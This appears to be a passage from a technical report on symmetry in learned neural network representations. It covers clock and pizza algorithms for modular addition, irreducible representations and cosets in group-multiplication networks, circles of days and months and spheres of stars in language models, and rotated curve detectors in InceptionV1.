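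½(cos wa + cos wb, sin wa + sin wb) = cos(w(a − b)/2) · (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2))

The average lies inside the circle, and its direction indicates a + b. For a given sum, all the averages lie on one line through the centre, like toppings along the middle of two opposite slices of pizza. The network can read off the sum with absolute values, which ReLU units provide easily, because |cos t| − |sin t| is roughly cos 2t. The resulting score is

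pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor makes the pizza less reliable when a and b are on nearly opposite sides of the circle, because their average is then close to the centre. With p = 7 and k = 1, both 5 + 4 and 6 + 3 give 2. The clock gives the right answer a score of 1 in both cases, but the pizza gives it 0.90 for the first pair and 0.22 for the second. Another frequency can compensate. With k = 2, the second pair scores 0.90.

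Zhong and colleagues tested the formulas by keeping a single circle in the embeddings of a network with fixed attention. The pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the resulting scores, compared with about 75% for the clock formula. The network's accuracy was 33% with one circle and 91% with three. They also measured how little the score for the right answer depends on a − b. This "distance irrelevance" is close to 0 for a pure pizza algorithm and close to 1 for a pure clock algorithm. It was 0.17 in the network with fixed attention and 0.85 in a standard transformer.

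As the strength of attention gradually increased, networks switched fairly abruptly from the pizza algorithm to the clock algorithm. Wider networks needed stronger attention to switch. Networks with different designs can therefore learn different algorithms even when the task, the data and the accuracy are the same.

Two later papers argue that the clock and pizza algorithms are less different than they seem. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes both as approximate versions of the Chinese Remainder Theorem. Under this theorem, a number's remainders after division by 3 and by 5 are enough to identify it among the numbers from 0 to 14. A prime modulus such as 59 cannot be split exactly into smaller factors, but each frequency still narrows the answer to numbers on one part of its circle. A few frequencies together identify the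 answer, and the number needed grows only with the logarithm of the modulus p. In this account, the clock and the pizza carry out one step of the same method in different ways.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, go further and argue that the clock does not occur naturally at all. They looked at the inputs to MLP neurons before the ReLU. For a single frequency, most of these have the form cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + ψ). If φ = ψ, this equals

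cos φ · (cos wa + cos wb) − sin φ · (sin wa + sin wb)

which depends only on the two coordinates of the pizza's average. All neurons with that frequency together then describe a flat disc. They found this disc in networks of both kinds, including a "clock" network that Zhong and colleagues had published, with two principal components explaining over 99% of the variance.

This is good evidence that both kinds of network use the same representation at that point. The scores of one kind still depend on a − b far more than those of the other, so the two must differ in later steps. The shape also varies with the architecture. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found a torus, the surface of a ring, in networks that receive the embeddings of a and b side by side instead of added together.

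Both sides of this debate concentrate on networks with circular embeddings. Among Zhong and colleagues' transformers that reached 100% validation accuracy, only 34% of those with one layer and 6–12% of those with two to four layers met the criterion for circularity. The criterion is strict because it requires each of the first four principal components to be almost a pure wave of one frequency. A network with two circles of equal size could fail it because PCA can mix their frequencies. But some networks had embeddings arranged in lines or more complicated curves, which Zhong and colleagues left for future study.

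### From frequencies to irreducible representations

Modular addition does not depend on the order of the inputs. In many other groups, order matters. The smallest such group consists of the six symmetries of an equilateral triangle: three rotations (by 0, 120 and 240 degrees) and three reflections. Centre the triangle on the origin with one corner on the horizontal axis. The rotation r by 120 degrees and the reflection s in the horizontal axis are the matrices

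r = rows (−0.5, −0.87) and (0.87, −0.5)

s = rows (1, 0) and (0, −1)

Reflecting and then rotating gives rs, with rows (−0.5, 0.87) and (0.87, 0.5). Rotating first gives sr, with rows (−0.5, −0.87) and (−0.87, 0.5), which is a different reflection.

These 2 × 2 matrices are an irreducible representation, or irrep, of the group. They cannot be split into 1 × 1 blocks, because that would require a line through the origin that every symmetry maps onto itself, and the rotation by 120 degrees moves every line. The group has two other irreps, both made of single numbers: the trivial irrep assigns 1 to every symmetry, and the sign irrep assigns 1 to rotations and −1 to reflections. For the cyclic group, each frequency k gives an irrep that represents the number a as a rotation of the plane by 2πka/p. A network that uses five frequencies therefore uses five irreps.

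Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, used this to generalise the clock algorithm to every finite group. Write ρ(a) for the matrix that an irrep assigns to a. The network looks up ρ(a) and ρ(b), multiplies them to get ρ(ab), and gives each answer c the score

tr(ρ(ab)ρ(c⁻¹)) = tr ρ(abc⁻¹)

where tr, the trace, is the sum of the diagonal entries and c⁻¹ is the inverse of c. The trace is largest for the identity matrix, which is what ρ(abc⁻¹) becomes when c = ab. For a cyclic group, the score is 2cos(w(a + b − c)). For the triangle, the right answer scores 2, the other two answers that differ from it by a rotation score −1, and the three that differ by a reflection score 0. Adding the sign irrep changes these values to 3, 0 and −1, so the lead grows from 2 to 3.

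They tested this on networks with one hidden layer that combined two permutations of five objects. These permutations form a group called S₅, which has 120 elements. In their main example, the sign irrep and the "standard" irrep, which consists of 4 × 4 matrices, accounted for nearly all the variance in the input embeddings. Removing the part of the neurons' activity that corresponded to ρ(ab) for the standard irrep raised the loss from about 0.000002 to 7.55.

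### Irreps or cosets

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, trained the same architecture on the same task and concluded that the network does not multiply matrices. Let στ be the permutation that applies τ first and then σ. To determine whether στ moves the object in place j to place i, the network only has to check whether the place to which τ moves that object is the same as the place from which σ moves an object to place i.

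A single neuron can check whether τ sends j to the same place that σ sends to i. Its weights map σ to one of five numbers, such as 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4, according to which place σ sends to i. They map τ to one of the same five numbers, with the opposite sign, according to where τ sends j. The two numbers add up to zero if the places match. Otherwise, the neuron or a partner with reversed signs becomes active, and the network lowers the scores of all permutations that send j to i. The 25 combinations of i and j are enough to identify any permutation.

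The permutations that move a given place to i form a coset of the subgroup of permutations that leave one place alone. A coset is the set we get by combining every member of a subgroup with one fixed element. The network also used cosets of other subgroups. Across 128 networks trained on S₅ and 100 on S₆, over 99% of neurons varied less within the cosets of some subgroup than overall, and for most of them the variation within cosets was almost zero.

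The interventions support this account. Reversing the sign of both neuron inputs left accuracy at 100%, because two numbers that cancel still cancel when both change sign. Reversing only one reduced accuracy to 0%. Replacing ReLU with the absolute value lowered the average loss, although the network had never trained with that function. This fits the coset account, because every neuron can then detect a mismatch in either direction without a partner, but the irrep account does not predict it.

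Stander and colleagues also explain why irreps appeared to fit. A quantity that depends only on which position σ sends to i is a linear combination of entries of σ's permutation matrix, a table of zeros and ones that records where each object goes. That matrix splits into the trivial irrep and the standard irrep, so weights that are constant on these cosets must lie in those two irreps. The coset description is more specific, because most combinations of the standard irrep's entries take more than five values and so aren't constant on these cosets.

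Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) combined the two accounts in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*. Each symmetry of the triangle rearranges its three corners, so the 2 × 2 irrep permutes a set of three vectors. Similarly, the standard irrep of S₅ permutes five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions. Wu and colleagues found that a neuron's weight for a permutation is the dot product of a fixed vector with one of these five. The weights therefore come from an irrep, as Chughtai and colleagues observed, and take only five values, as Stander and colleagues observed.

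They also held their explanation to a stricter standard of evidence by turning it into a program that uses a network's weights to calculate an accuracy the network is guaranteed to reach. A good explanation should make this faster than trying every input, since the program can use the structure it describes. Their program ran three times faster and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks trained on S₅. The guarantee was weaker for the other 55%, which may mean that the explanation was incomplete or that the calculation underestimated their accuracy. They could not get useful guarantees from the earlier explanations alone.

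### Why training finds irreps

Irreps are a natural result of symmetry. If we shift a wave by s steps, we get

cos(w(a + s)) = cos ws · cos wa − sin ws · sin wa

which is a combination of the cosine and sine at the same frequency. Shifting never mixes frequencies. Any set of functions on the cyclic group that is closed under shifts and linear combinations is built from such pairs and the constant function, and for other groups irreps have the same role. Marchetti, Hillar and colleagues (2023), in *Harmonics of Learning*, connected this to learned weights by showing that invariance under a finite group can force a network's weights to recover that group's Fourier transform. But this still leaves the question of why training would lead to a symmetric solution.

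*Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analyses a two-layer network that squares the input to each neuron and trains on the complete multiplication table of a finite group. It proves that, from random starting weights, every neuron ends up with a single non-trivial irrep (together with its complex conjugate) and its input and output weights become aligned.

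The cyclic case shows why alignment matters. Suppose a neuron's input weights are cos(wa + α) and cos(wb + β), and its output weight for the answer c is cos(wc + γ). Squaring the sum of the inputs produces a term cos(w(a + b) + α + β). Multiplied by the output weight, it becomes

½cos(w(a + b − c) + α + β − γ) + ½cos(w(a + b + c) + α + β + γ)

If γ = α + β, the first part is the score the algorithm needs, and it is the same for every neuron with that frequency. The second part still depends on α and β, but it averages out, along with the other terms from the square, if α and β are spread evenly and independently over many neurons.

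He and colleagues prove that training produces this alignment. For commutative groups, they also show that random starting weights spread the neurons evenly over the non-trivial irreps. Within each neuron, the irrep that is strongest at the start almost always becomes dominant, which explains how a random seed could determine a neuron's frequency. When the inputs are longer sequences of group elements, *Sequential Group Composition* (2026) finds that networks learn irreps one after another, in an order set by their importance.

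The proof does not explain grokking, because the network it covers sees every pair in training, which leaves no test set. It explains why each neuron settles on one frequency, but not why the network as a whole uses so few. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied had 512 neurons, enough for about nine at each of the 56 frequencies, yet it relied on only five frequencies. Weight decay and the embedding shared by all neurons are plausible reasons, since the analysis includes neither.

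### The five checks

The symmetry is easy to name. If we increase a by s and b by t, the right answer increases by s + t. A network's scores F have this symmetry if

F(c + s + t | a + s, b + t) = F(c | a, b)

for all shifts s and t, which means that they depend only on a + b − c. Any network with perfect accuracy chooses its answers in this way, so the claim is informative only if it concerns the scores or the internal representation. A pure clock satisfies the equation for all p² combinations of shifts. A pure pizza satisfies it only for the p combinations with s = t, because other shifts change a − b. Both place the inputs on circles that turn by a fixed angle with each step.

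The architecture does not impose this symmetry, because it treats the numbers as arbitrary labels. Wu and colleagues make the same point about networks trained on S₅, whose scores approximately respect the group in both inputs. But the symmetry between a and b fails the second check in a network that begins by adding their embeddings, because swapping a and b cannot change the output.

A suitable null baseline is a network with perfect accuracy but no preferred frequencies. Such a network could give every right answer one score and every wrong answer the same lower score. Its scores would contain all 56 frequencies at equal strength, as in the last row of the table for p = 7. Any five frequencies would then explain 5/56 of the variance, or about 9%, whereas the five in the real network explained 95%.

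Whether the same structure recurs across networks depends on how much detail we require. Chughtai and colleagues trained networks on seven groups, with two architectures and four seeds each, and found that a small set of irreducible representations explained at least 93% of the variance in the embeddings on average. They also trained 50 networks on S₅ that differed only in seed.

| Detail | What happened across runs |
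|---|---|
| Embeddings built from a few irreps | Recurred in every group that Chughtai and colleagues tested |
| Which irreps, or which frequencies | Varied with the seed; on S₅, sign and standard were the most common |
| Number of irreps | Varied with the seed; most often two on S₅ |
| Order of learning | Sign irrep consistently first on S₅; otherwise variable |
| Clock-like or pizza-like scores | Depended mainly on the strength of attention and the width |
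| Clearly circular embeddings | 34% of one-layer transformers in the experiments by Zhong and colleagues |

Chughtai and colleagues call it weak universality when networks draw on the same family of solutions but the random seed influences which ones each network uses.

Ablations by Nanda and colleagues and sign reversals by Stander and colleagues show that the networks use the structure, so it also passes the fifth check.

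The experiments of Chughtai and colleagues also help show where the symmetry comes from. Two of their groups, addition mod 118 and the rotations and reflections of a regular polygon with 59 sides, have 118 elements each. Networks trained on either group have the same inputs and architecture, and only the table of right answers differs. In networks without attention, a few irreps of the group used in training explained over 99% of the variance in the input embeddings in both cases. The training target therefore determines which symmetry appears. Language models, by contrast, are not trained on a group operation, so a pattern such as the circle of months has to come from the statistics of text, as Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026) point out in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*.

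## Circles and spheres in language models

Several language models represent the days of the week in order around a circle, and do the same with the months. Researchers have proposed an explanation for these circles and tested whether the models use them to calculate.

### A search for features that need a plane

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, used SAEs to look for features that no single direction can capture. Each SAE latent is a single direction, but to rebuild points all around a circle with few active latents, an SAE tends to learn many latents that point in different directions within the same plane. Engels and colleagues therefore grouped latents with similar directions, rebuilt the activations from one group at a time, and plotted the principal components of the result.

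Of 1,000 groups in GPT-2, one contained the days of the week, another the months and a third the years of the twentieth century, each in order around a circle. Mistral 7B, a larger language model, also had circles for days and months. The first component reflected how strongly the feature was active, so the circles usually appeared in the second and third.

Two ordinary features can also fill a plane. To rule this out, Engels and colleagues called a two-dimensional feature reducible if some choice of axes splits it into two parts that are statistically independent or never active together. A circle is not reducible in either way, because its horizontal coordinate limits the vertical one to at most two values, and both coordinates are nonzero at most points. On a combined score for irreducibility, the groups for days, months and years ranked 9th, 28th and 15th of the 1,000. These ranks are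 high, but Engels and colleagues had already picked out the three groups by eye, and they plotted the components that showed each circle most clearly.

### Replacing one day with another

To find out whether models use the circles, Engels and colleagues asked them to complete sentences such as "Two days from Monday is".

| Model | Weekday questions right, of 49 | Month questions right, of 144 |
|---|---|---|
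| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |
| Expected from guessing | 7 | 12 |

GPT-2 has both circles and does no better than guessing, so the presence of a circle says little about what a model can do.

In the two larger models, Engels and colleagues edited the activations at the word for the day or month. They reduced these activations to five principal components and fitted a linear map from the components to a circle. Then they moved the activation from, say, Monday's point on the circle to Thursday's, and set everything outside the plane of the circle to its average. In the early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the layer's whole activation with one from a prompt about Thursday. The effect faded around layers 15 to 17, where the models copy the day to the last position in the prompt.

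The fitted map used the correct labels, which is a possible weakness. Engels and colleagues repeated the experiment in Mistral with the plane from the SAE. With that plane, the new answer outscored the old one by an average of 2.01 at layer 8, compared with 2.58 with the fitted map. The SAE's plane also worked at layer 6, where the map fitted at layer 8 had almost no effect. When the researchers moved activations to arbitrary points inside and outside the circle, the answer depended on the angle.

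These are good causal tests of whether the model uses the plane to identify which day the prompt mentions. They are weaker tests of symmetry, because moving an activation to Thursday's point would also work if the seven points lay around the circle in a scrambled order, provided that later layers could distinguish them.

### Why word counts produce a circle

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, trace the circles to how often words occur near each other. Their theory concerns word embeddings. Let P_ij be the probability of finding words i and j in the same short stretch of text, and let P_i and P_j be their overall frequencies. The matrix

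M_ij = (P_ij − P_i·P_j) / ½(P_ij + P_i·P_j)

is close to the pointwise mutual information of the two words. Standard embedding algorithms such as word2vec approximately give each word the coordinates √|λ|·v, where v is the word's entry in an eigenvector of M and λ is the eigenvalue. The geometry of the months therefore depends on the eigenvectors of M.

Suppose the entry for two months depends only on the interval between them, so that January and March have the same entry as November and January. Each row of the matrix is then the previous row shifted by one place, which makes the matrix circulant. The eigenvectors of every circulant matrix are sines and cosines.

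With the four seasons, for example, the entry might be 1 for a season with itself, 0.4 for neighbouring seasons and 0.1 for opposite ones. The row for spring is then (1, 0.4, 0.1, 0.4), and the other rows are shifted copies of it.

| Values for spring, summer, autumn, winter | Calculation | Eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 + 0.4 + 0.1 + 0.4 | 1.9 |
| 1, 0, −1, 0 | 1 − 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 0, 1, 0, −1 | 1 − 0.1 | 0.9 |
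| 1, −1, 1, −1 | 1 − 0.4 + 0.1 − 0.4 | 0.3 |

The first pattern is the same for every season, and subtracting the average removes it. The second and third are a cosine and a sine. Shifting the year by one season turns one into the other, and since the shift leaves the matrix unchanged, the two must have the same eigenvalue. After scaling, spring lies at (0.67, 0), summer at (0, 0.67), autumn at (−0.67, 0) and winter at (0, −0.67), so the seasons form a circle in the right order. The last pattern adds a third coordinate of 0.27 for spring and autumn and −0.27 for summer and winter, which bends the circle into a saddle. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) also found a similar ripple for the months in real data.

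The calendar circle dominates because words for nearby times occur together more often than words for distant ones. In Wikipedia, Karkada and colleagues found that the entries for months fall roughly exponentially with the interval between them, and they prove that with such a decline, slower waves have larger amplitudes. Symmetry alone would not make the circle dominate. If opposite seasons had the entry 0.4 and neighbours 0.1, the matrix would still be circulant, but the alternating pattern would have the eigenvalue 1.2 and the circular pair only 0.6, so the main direction would separate spring and autumn from summer and winter.

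The predicted shapes agreed well with embeddings computed from 2.7 billion words of Wikipedia and with the activations of Gemma 2 2B, a language model. The theory predicted the relative sizes of the waves correctly but usually not their absolute size. Karkada and colleagues attribute the errors in absolute size to a simplifying assumption about the eigenvalues. "May" does not fit the circle of months in word embeddings because it is also a verb. In Gemma's activations, it falls in the correct place when the prompt makes clear that it is a month.

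### Erasing what the months have in common

If the circle came only from how often months occur near each other, erasing those counts should destroy it. Karkada and colleagues summarise their test as removing all sentences in which two months appear, but they actually edited the matrix, replacing P_ij with P_i·P_j for every pair of months, which sets all the month–month entries to zero. They did not delete text and retrain a language model. Deleting sentences would have been a somewhat different test, because it would also have removed other words from the counts.

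With a 25,000-word vocabulary and 1,000-dimensional embeddings, the months still formed a circle in the right order, and the dot products between their embeddings closely matched the erased entries. The information must have come from other words. For example, "ski" appears more often near "December" than near "August", while "beach" appears more often near "August".

Karkada and colleagues model this with a hidden variable t, the time of year. Each seasonal word i has a preferred time t_i, and its probability rises and falls around that time:

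P(i | t) = P(i)·[1 + g(t − t_i)]

where g is the same function for every word and averages zero over the year. If words occur independently once t is known, averaging over the year gives

P(i, j) = P(i)·P(j)·[1 + K(t_i − t_j)]

where K(t_i − t_j) is the average of g(t − t_i)·g(t − t_j). The matrix of all seasonal words is therefore circulant when their preferred times are evenly spaced, and the months are just twelve of its rows.

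This explains the robustness. Suppose, for simplicity, that the matrix entry for two words is κ times the cosine of the angle between their times of year. With N evenly spaced words, the two eigenvalues of the circular pair are both κN/2. The erased block is a matrix of the same kind for twelve words, so its largest eigenvalue is 6κ. This is 12/N of the circular pair's eigenvalue, or 12% for 100 seasonal words and 1.2% for 1,000.

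Karkada and colleagues also tested the explanation with small sets of words. Ten strongly seasonal words were enough to restore the circle of months from a matrix with no month–month entries, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" did not restore the order. They chose the seasonal words by how closely their embeddings matched those of the months, which makes success more likely. Randomly chosen words also reduced the error as more were added, but more slowly. Information about the time of year is evidently spread widely across the vocabulary.

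### Chords with a non-commutative symmetry

Storan and colleagues extend the theory from cyclic shifts to any finite group, and to continuous ones such as rotations. They assume that the matrix does not change when a group element g acts on both words:

M(gx, gy) = M(x, y)

Applying g to an eigenvector of such a matrix gives another eigenvector with the same eigenvalue. The eigenvectors that share an eigenvalue are therefore built from irreps, and the word coordinates are entries of the irreps' matrices. The group determines which patterns are possible, but their sizes depend on the text.

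To study the months of the year, Storan and colleagues used a 17-million-word sample of Wikipedia. A function of only the interval between months explained 87% of the variance in the months' entries. In the first four components, the predicted positions had an average cosine similarity of 0.96 with the real ones, compared with 0.35 after shuffling the labels. The similarity was 0.90 when they did not separate the month of May from the verb "may". The symmetry is only approximate, since the first two eigenvalues were 2.17 and 1.59 and would be equal if it were exact.

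Storan and colleagues used music to test a larger symmetry group. They counted which chords occur near each other in 371 Bach chorales and analysed the 24 major and minor triads. Transposition moves a chord up or down by semitones, and inversion turns major chords into minor ones and vice versa. Together these operations form a group of 24 elements with the same structure as the symmetries of a regular twelve-sided polygon. As with the triangle, the result depends on the order in which the operations are applied.

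The full matrix for 24 chords has 300 independent entries. Averaging the entries that should be equal under transposition and inversion left 19 numbers, which still explained 82.2% of the variance. None of 2,000 random relabellings of the chords explained nearly as much. Requiring symmetry under transposition alone left 26 numbers and explained 83.0%, so adding inversion lowered the explained variance by only 0.8 percentage points.

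The theory predicts that major and minor chords lie on interleaved circles of the same radius. In the main plane of the embeddings, predicted and real positions had a cosine similarity of 0.98. Each semitone moves a chord 150 degrees around its circle. A fifth is seven semitones, or 1,050 degrees, which is 30 degrees short of three full turns, so neighbours on each circle are a fifth apart, as in the circle of fifths from music theory. This is a real example of the point about the seasons, since several circular orders fit the symmetry and the statistics of the music determine which one appears.

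A similar pattern appeared in ChordBERT, a small transformer trained on chord sequences, with a similarity of 0.91 compared with 0.29 for shuffled labels. Storan and colleagues chose the layer where the pattern was strong, and these baselines do not account for that choice.

### A sphere of stars

The largest claim is that language models represent 188 stars and constellations on a sphere, from which a linear map can read their real positions. According to Storan and colleagues, Berdnikov and Liokumovich reported this in *Sky sphere representation in language models* (2026), using prompts about closeness in the sky. They also asked whether the statistics of text could explain the sphere.

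Storan and colleagues reanalysed the published activations. If the similarity of two objects depends only on the angle between them in the sky, the theory predicts spherical harmonics, which are the equivalent of sines and cosines on a sphere. Let p and q be unit vectors that point to the two objects, so that p·q is the cosine of the angle between them, and suppose that the similarity is

a(p·q) + b(p·q)²

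with a and b positive.

The first term is the dot product of the vectors √a·p and √a·q, which have three coordinates each. These vectors place every object on an ordinary sphere. The second term needs further coordinates, because

(p·q)² = Σ (p_i·p_j)(q_i·q_j), summed over all i and j

is a dot product of products of coordinates. Writing p = (x, y, z), these products are xy, yz, xz and the three squares. The squares always add up to 1, so they contribute only two independent coordinates once we subtract the average. That makes five in all, the spherical harmonics of degree two. The next degree has seven. A sphere alone would appear only if similarity changed in exact proportion to the cosine of the angle.

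In Mistral Large 2, the first four components were mostly of degree one and the next four mostly of degree two, instead of the ideal three and five. There was an extra degree-one component because the first component largely separated stars from constellations. Five of the seven models had a similar order of degrees. Mixtral 8x22B was a borderline case, and GPT-OSS-120B showed little of the pattern.

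Storan and colleagues present this as a correction, arguing that the representation is a set of spherical harmonics rather than a sphere. The two descriptions differ less than this implies, because the extra coordinates are functions of the same position in the sky. They bend the sphere into more dimensions, as the third coordinate bends the circle of seasons, and a linear map can still read out positions. The correction matters for the explanation, because a similarity based on angle predicts the additional harmonics.

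Angle accounted for 49% of the variance in the similarities in Mistral Large 2, for between 40% and 58% in the five models with the clear pattern, and for 7% in GPT-OSS-120B.

The evidence that the pattern comes from text is weaker for stars than for months. Storan and colleagues searched 24 old astronomy books and kept the four in which co-occurrence correlated significantly with closeness in the sky. Embeddings from these four had a cosine similarity of 0.55 with the true positions, compared with 0.22 for shuffled labels. About one book in 24 would pass such a test by chance, so four is more than expected. But the books were selected for nearly the same property that their embeddings then showed. The Wikipedia sample, 130 times larger, showed no such correlation.

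### When a smooth sequence looks like a circle

Sines and cosines often appear in PCA, and they are weak evidence of a cycle. Items whose similarity falls smoothly along a sequence tend to produce them, even if the sequence has two ends. In a plot of the first two components, such a sequence bends into a horseshoe. In 2023, Shinn called such wave patterns "phantom oscillations".

Consider four stages of a life, from childhood to old age, with similarities of 1, 0.4, 0.1 and 0 at distances of zero to three stages. Childhood and old age are now the least similar pair, so there is no cycle. After centring, the first two components are

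(0.62, 0.33, −0.33, −0.62) with eigenvalue 1.16

(0.5, −0.5, −0.5, 0.5) with eigenvalue 0.70

Scaled as before, the four stages lie at (0.67, 0.42), (0.36, −0.42), (−0.36, −0.42) and (−0.67, 0.42). They go around the centre in the right order, so this open sequence would pass a test that checked only the order around a circle. The wider gap between the last stage and the first shows that the sequence is open. It is 116 degrees, compared with about 81 degrees between successive stages.

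Karkada and colleagues' theory covers this case. For historical years, which do not repeat, it predicts an open curve made of waves, and they found one in word embeddings and in Gemma. In their explanation, smooth order still produces waves, and that order comes from co-occurrence. Whether the sequence closes has to be checked separately.

Shuffling labels does not test this, because it destroys the smooth order as well as the cycle. Even the 87% for months is weaker evidence than it looks. If twelve items form an open sequence and their similarity falls as exp(−Δ/2) with the distance Δ between them, a function of distance around a circle still explains 75% of the variance among the pairs, because few of the pairs that are close on the circle are at opposite ends of the sequence.

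Other results do escape the objection:

- Karkada and colleagues plotted the raw entries for months at each interval and found little variation between months, with a good fit to a curve that repeats every year. An open sequence would make December and January an exception.
- In Llama-3.1-8B, adjacent days are between 44 and 60 degrees apart, including Sunday and Monday. Even spacing would be 51 degrees, which leaves little room for a gap.
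- For chords, imposing the symmetry improved predictions from little data. A model fitted to 12 chorales with the symmetry predicted the embeddings of other chorales about as well as one fitted to roughly 50 without it. A false symmetry would have introduced errors.
- The interventions by Engels and colleagues measure changes in answers, so their result does not depend on how a plot looks.

The ordering of harmonics in the model's representation of the sky, with slow variations first, is weaker evidence for rotational symmetry, because any similarity that falls smoothly with distance across a sphere tends to produce that ordering. The better evidence is that angle explains about half of the variance.

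### Adding months without turning the circle

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B answers "six months after August" by adding 6 and 8 to get 14, then converting 14 to February. It does not use the other possible method of rotating August's point halfway around the circle.

They first located where the model combines the month with the number of months. At the last position of the prompt, just before the MLP in layer 18, they could replace either input separately and get the predicted answer over 95% of the time. Just after that MLP, they could no longer replace the inputs separately, but they could replace the answer. However, they could not reliably read a circle of months at this position until layers 22 to 25.

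Feucht and colleagues tested what the model had computed by layer 18 by transplanting parts of activations between tasks. When they took the relevant part of the activation from the prompt "6+8=" and inserted it into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". When they inserted the result of "six months after August" into an addition prompt, the model tended to answer 14, not 2. This worked in over 60% of cases, counting answers that were too high by exactly 100 as successes. The model therefore distinguishes 14 from 2 at this stage, although both correspond to February. Some of its wrong answers come from converting the sum to a month. For month questions it got wrong, such as twenty months after October, the transplant still produced the correct sum, here 30, in 63% of cases.

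The model does use circles for the addition, but they represent ordinary numbers. Feucht and colleagues found waves with periods such as 2, 5 and 10 in the activations. The same 28 neurons in layer 18 compute these waves for plain sums, months, days and hours. Feucht and colleagues could steer the answers about months with directions learned from plain addition, but they had to amplify the waves tenfold, so these directions may not be the whole mechanism.

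This result is compatible with the earlier interventions. Engels and colleagues changed the circle in early layers at the word for the input month, where it represents the month mentioned in the question. Feucht and colleagues studied the later step that combines the month with the number. The circle provides an input to that step, but at least in this model, the step does not rotate the circle.

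Llama's representation of the months is approximately symmetric, but its errors are further evidence that its way of adding to them is not. If the model treated all months alike, moving the starting month forward by one would move the answer forward by one and leave accuracy unchanged. Instead, most of its errors on intervals of up to a year came when the count went past December, as in "two months after December".

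### Seven points or a continuous ring

A circle through the points for the seven days of the week suggests that the positions between them also have meaning, such as late on Monday. Engels and colleagues found some support for this in Mistral, where the phrase "very early" moved a day's activation towards the previous day and "very late" moved it towards the next.

In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) tested the idea in Llama-3.1-8B and two other models. In Llama, the hour of the day shifted the activation along the circle by at most 6.3 degrees, and phrases such as "very rainy" caused shifts of similar size. Moving an activation halfway to the next day changed the model's prediction of the hour by less than 0.02 hours. Moving it the same distance along a direction outside the circle's plane changed the prediction by one to two hours, so the model evidently encodes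 the hour outside that plane.

Gupta and colleagues also tried sentences that left the day uncertain, such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday". Uncertainty mostly moved activations inwards along the line from the centre to one of the two days, without filling the space between the days. In ordinary web text, the activations for a given day were widely scattered. Most of the scatter came from the preceding words, which shifted all seven days together. Subtracting that common shift left seven separate clusters, one for each day.

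Finally, the researchers moved activations around the circle at a constant speed, starting in an early layer. The model's output changed slowly near each day and quickly between days. Part of this pattern arises because the model scores a discrete set of day names, and researchers do not fully understand what such plateaus mean. But the different tests all indicate that the relevant group is the seven shifts of the week, not all rotations of a circle. They do not rule out continuous rings for concepts that vary continuously, such as colour.

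### How the symmetries fare on the five checks

| Check | Days and months | Chords | Stars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named | Shifts by whole days or months | Transpositions and inversions | All rotations of the sky |
| Not built in | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Exceeds a null baseline | Passes, including a test of closure | Passes | In part; angle explains about half the variance in most models |
| Recurs across runs | Found in several models; no test with new seeds | Found in embeddings and one transformer; no test with new seeds | Clear in five of seven models; no test with new seeds |
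| Used by the network | The position on the circle, yes; its rotation, apparently not in Llama | No intervention | No intervention by Storan and colleagues |

The second check is as easy here as it was for modular addition, because nothing in a transformer's design places "Tuesday" next to "Monday".

On the fourth check, agreement between models of different sizes and developers is in one respect stronger evidence than new seeds would be, but it is weaker in another because it does not show how often a given model would develop the circle if retrained. According to the theory, the best word embeddings for a given matrix M differ only by a rotation or reflection, so a new seed could change the plane in which the circle lies but not its shape. There is no such guarantee for large language models.

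The fifth check was meant to test whether a model uses the symmetry, but in the calendar example a model can pass it without doing so. The test with one-seventh of a turn would succeed whether the later layers rotate the circle or only recognise seven points. To tell these apart, researchers have to follow the calculation further, as Feucht and colleagues did.

### Whether an inherited symmetry is emergent

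The symmetry of the calendar circle very probably comes from the data. Exceptions to the symmetry also support this explanation. Years near the two world wars appear together unusually often in Wikipedia, and the curve of historical years has kinks at the same dates. "May" is no longer on the circle when its counts include the verb. A more direct test would be to retrain a language model on text without the regular seasonal pattern and see whether the circle disappears.

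A symmetry that comes from the data still counts as emergent under this report's definition, because the architecture does not impose it. Training also does more than copy the co-occurrences between months, since it recovers the relations between months even after those co-occurrences are erased.

Whether the circle is emergent in the physicist's sense is more doubtful, although it does resemble the random walk. Karkada and colleagues call the circle a collective effect of many words. The number of seasonal words, N, corresponds to the number of steps in the walk, and the effect of disturbing a fixed set of entries shrinks roughly as 1/N. But the random walk acquires full rotational symmetry from a rule that has only quarter-turn symmetry, whereas the model of seasonal words is symmetric from the start, because every word follows the same curve g around its own time of year. A larger vocabulary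 makes this symmetry more robust but doesn't create it.

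## Learned invariance to rotations, shifts and other input changes

The shift from Monday to Tuesday acts on words, so researchers can test it only by writing new prompts. With pictures, molecules and other spatial data, they can test more directly by rotating the input and seeing what happens to the output.

### Rotated copies of one curve detector

Olah, Cammarata and colleagues described an early example in *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks* (2020). They studied InceptionV1, a convolutional network that names the objects in photographs. Some of its neurons form a family of rotated copies, each responding to the same curve at a different angle.

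The weights between such families match as well. A curve detector gets positive weights from detectors of similarly oriented curves in the layer below, and negative weights from detectors of opposite ones. For the next detector in the family, the whole pattern turns by the corresponding angle. If w(θ, φ) is the weight from the detector for angle θ to the detector for angle φ, then approximately

w(θ + s, φ + s) = w(θ, φ)

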